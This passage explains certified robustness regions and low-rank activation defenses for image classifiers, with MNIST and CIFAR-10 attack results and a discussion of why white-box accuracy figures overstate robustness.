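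In general, the certified region is a polyhedron that can extend indefinitely in some directions. Neither the polyhedron nor the ball from randomized smoothing has to contain the other. In Pal and colleagues' MNIST experiment, with every image scaled to length 1, the certified accuracy of a smoothed convolutional network fell below 10%, the level of random guessing, at an ℓ2 budget of about 0.06. Attacks restricted to the new classifier's certified polyhedra reduced the network's actual accuracy below 10% at a budget of about 0.4. The certificate guarantees that these attacks cannot change the new classifier's answer. The comparison shows that such regions contain perturbations that fool a smoothed network, but not which classifier is more robust to unrestricted ℓ2 attacks. Pal and colleagues also smoothed their own classifier, which gives it an ordinary ℓ2 certificate.

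The theory requires clean training inputs that lie exactly on the subspaces and span them. For ten classes with 20-dimensional subspaces in general position, 200 inputs are enough to span all ten, for any d of at least 200. But spanning the subspaces does not ensure correct labels, because a combination may use inputs from the wrong class. Pal and colleagues leave noisy training data and curved manifolds to future work.

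Extra training inputs can shrink the certified region. Adding a third class A input at (0.8, 0.6) to the small example creates a wall that cuts off a corner of the square, so the region around x ends where the second coordinate reaches 0.17 instead of 0.5. Just beyond that limit, the answer is still A, but both class A inputs now vote. The certificate requires the same training inputs to vote, so it no longer applies. The size of a certified region is therefore an unreliable guide to how much a learner gains from more data.

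### Low-rank activations without a certificate

Sanyal, Kanade and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via Deep Low-Rank Representations*, reduced the dimension inside the network and left the input unchanged. During training, they attached an extra branch to a chosen layer to approximate its activations (its outputs) using a matrix of limited rank. A penalty on the approximation error pushes the activations towards a low-dimensional subspace, and a second penalty stops the network from reducing that error by making all activations tiny. The branch is not used for predictions.

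They trained only on clean images and measured robustness with projected gradient descent. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 after 20 attack steps. Unlike black-box attacks, white-box attacks use the gradients of the network under attack.

| Network and attack | ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | ℓ∞ budget 20/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, white-box | 31.0% | 4.5% |
| Low-rank activations, white-box | 78.5% | 76.6% |
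| Low-rank activations, black-box | 56.8% | 20.6% |

The low-rank network matched the ordinary network's clean accuracy of 95.4%, but it is less robust than the white-box results suggest. An adversary with full access to a network can also use any black-box attack, so the low-rank network's true robust accuracy is at most 56.8% at the smaller budget and 20.6% at the larger one. The white-box attack missed many adversarial examples, probably because the network's gradients were of little use in finding them. The attack was also weak against the ordinary network, which kept 31% accuracy at 8/255, whereas other attacks reduce such networks to nearly zero.

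Low-rank activations also provide no certificate by themselves. The layers before the low-rank subspace are nonlinear and can turn a small change in the input into a large change within that subspace. Projecting the input itself avoids this for ℓ2 perturbations. In a smaller ResNet-18, applying the low-rank penalty to one layer raised white-box accuracy at 8/255 only from 26.7% to 31.3%, while applying it to two layers raised accuracy to 37.6%. These figures are again upper bounds on robust accuracy, so it is unclear how much of the gain would survive a stronger attack.
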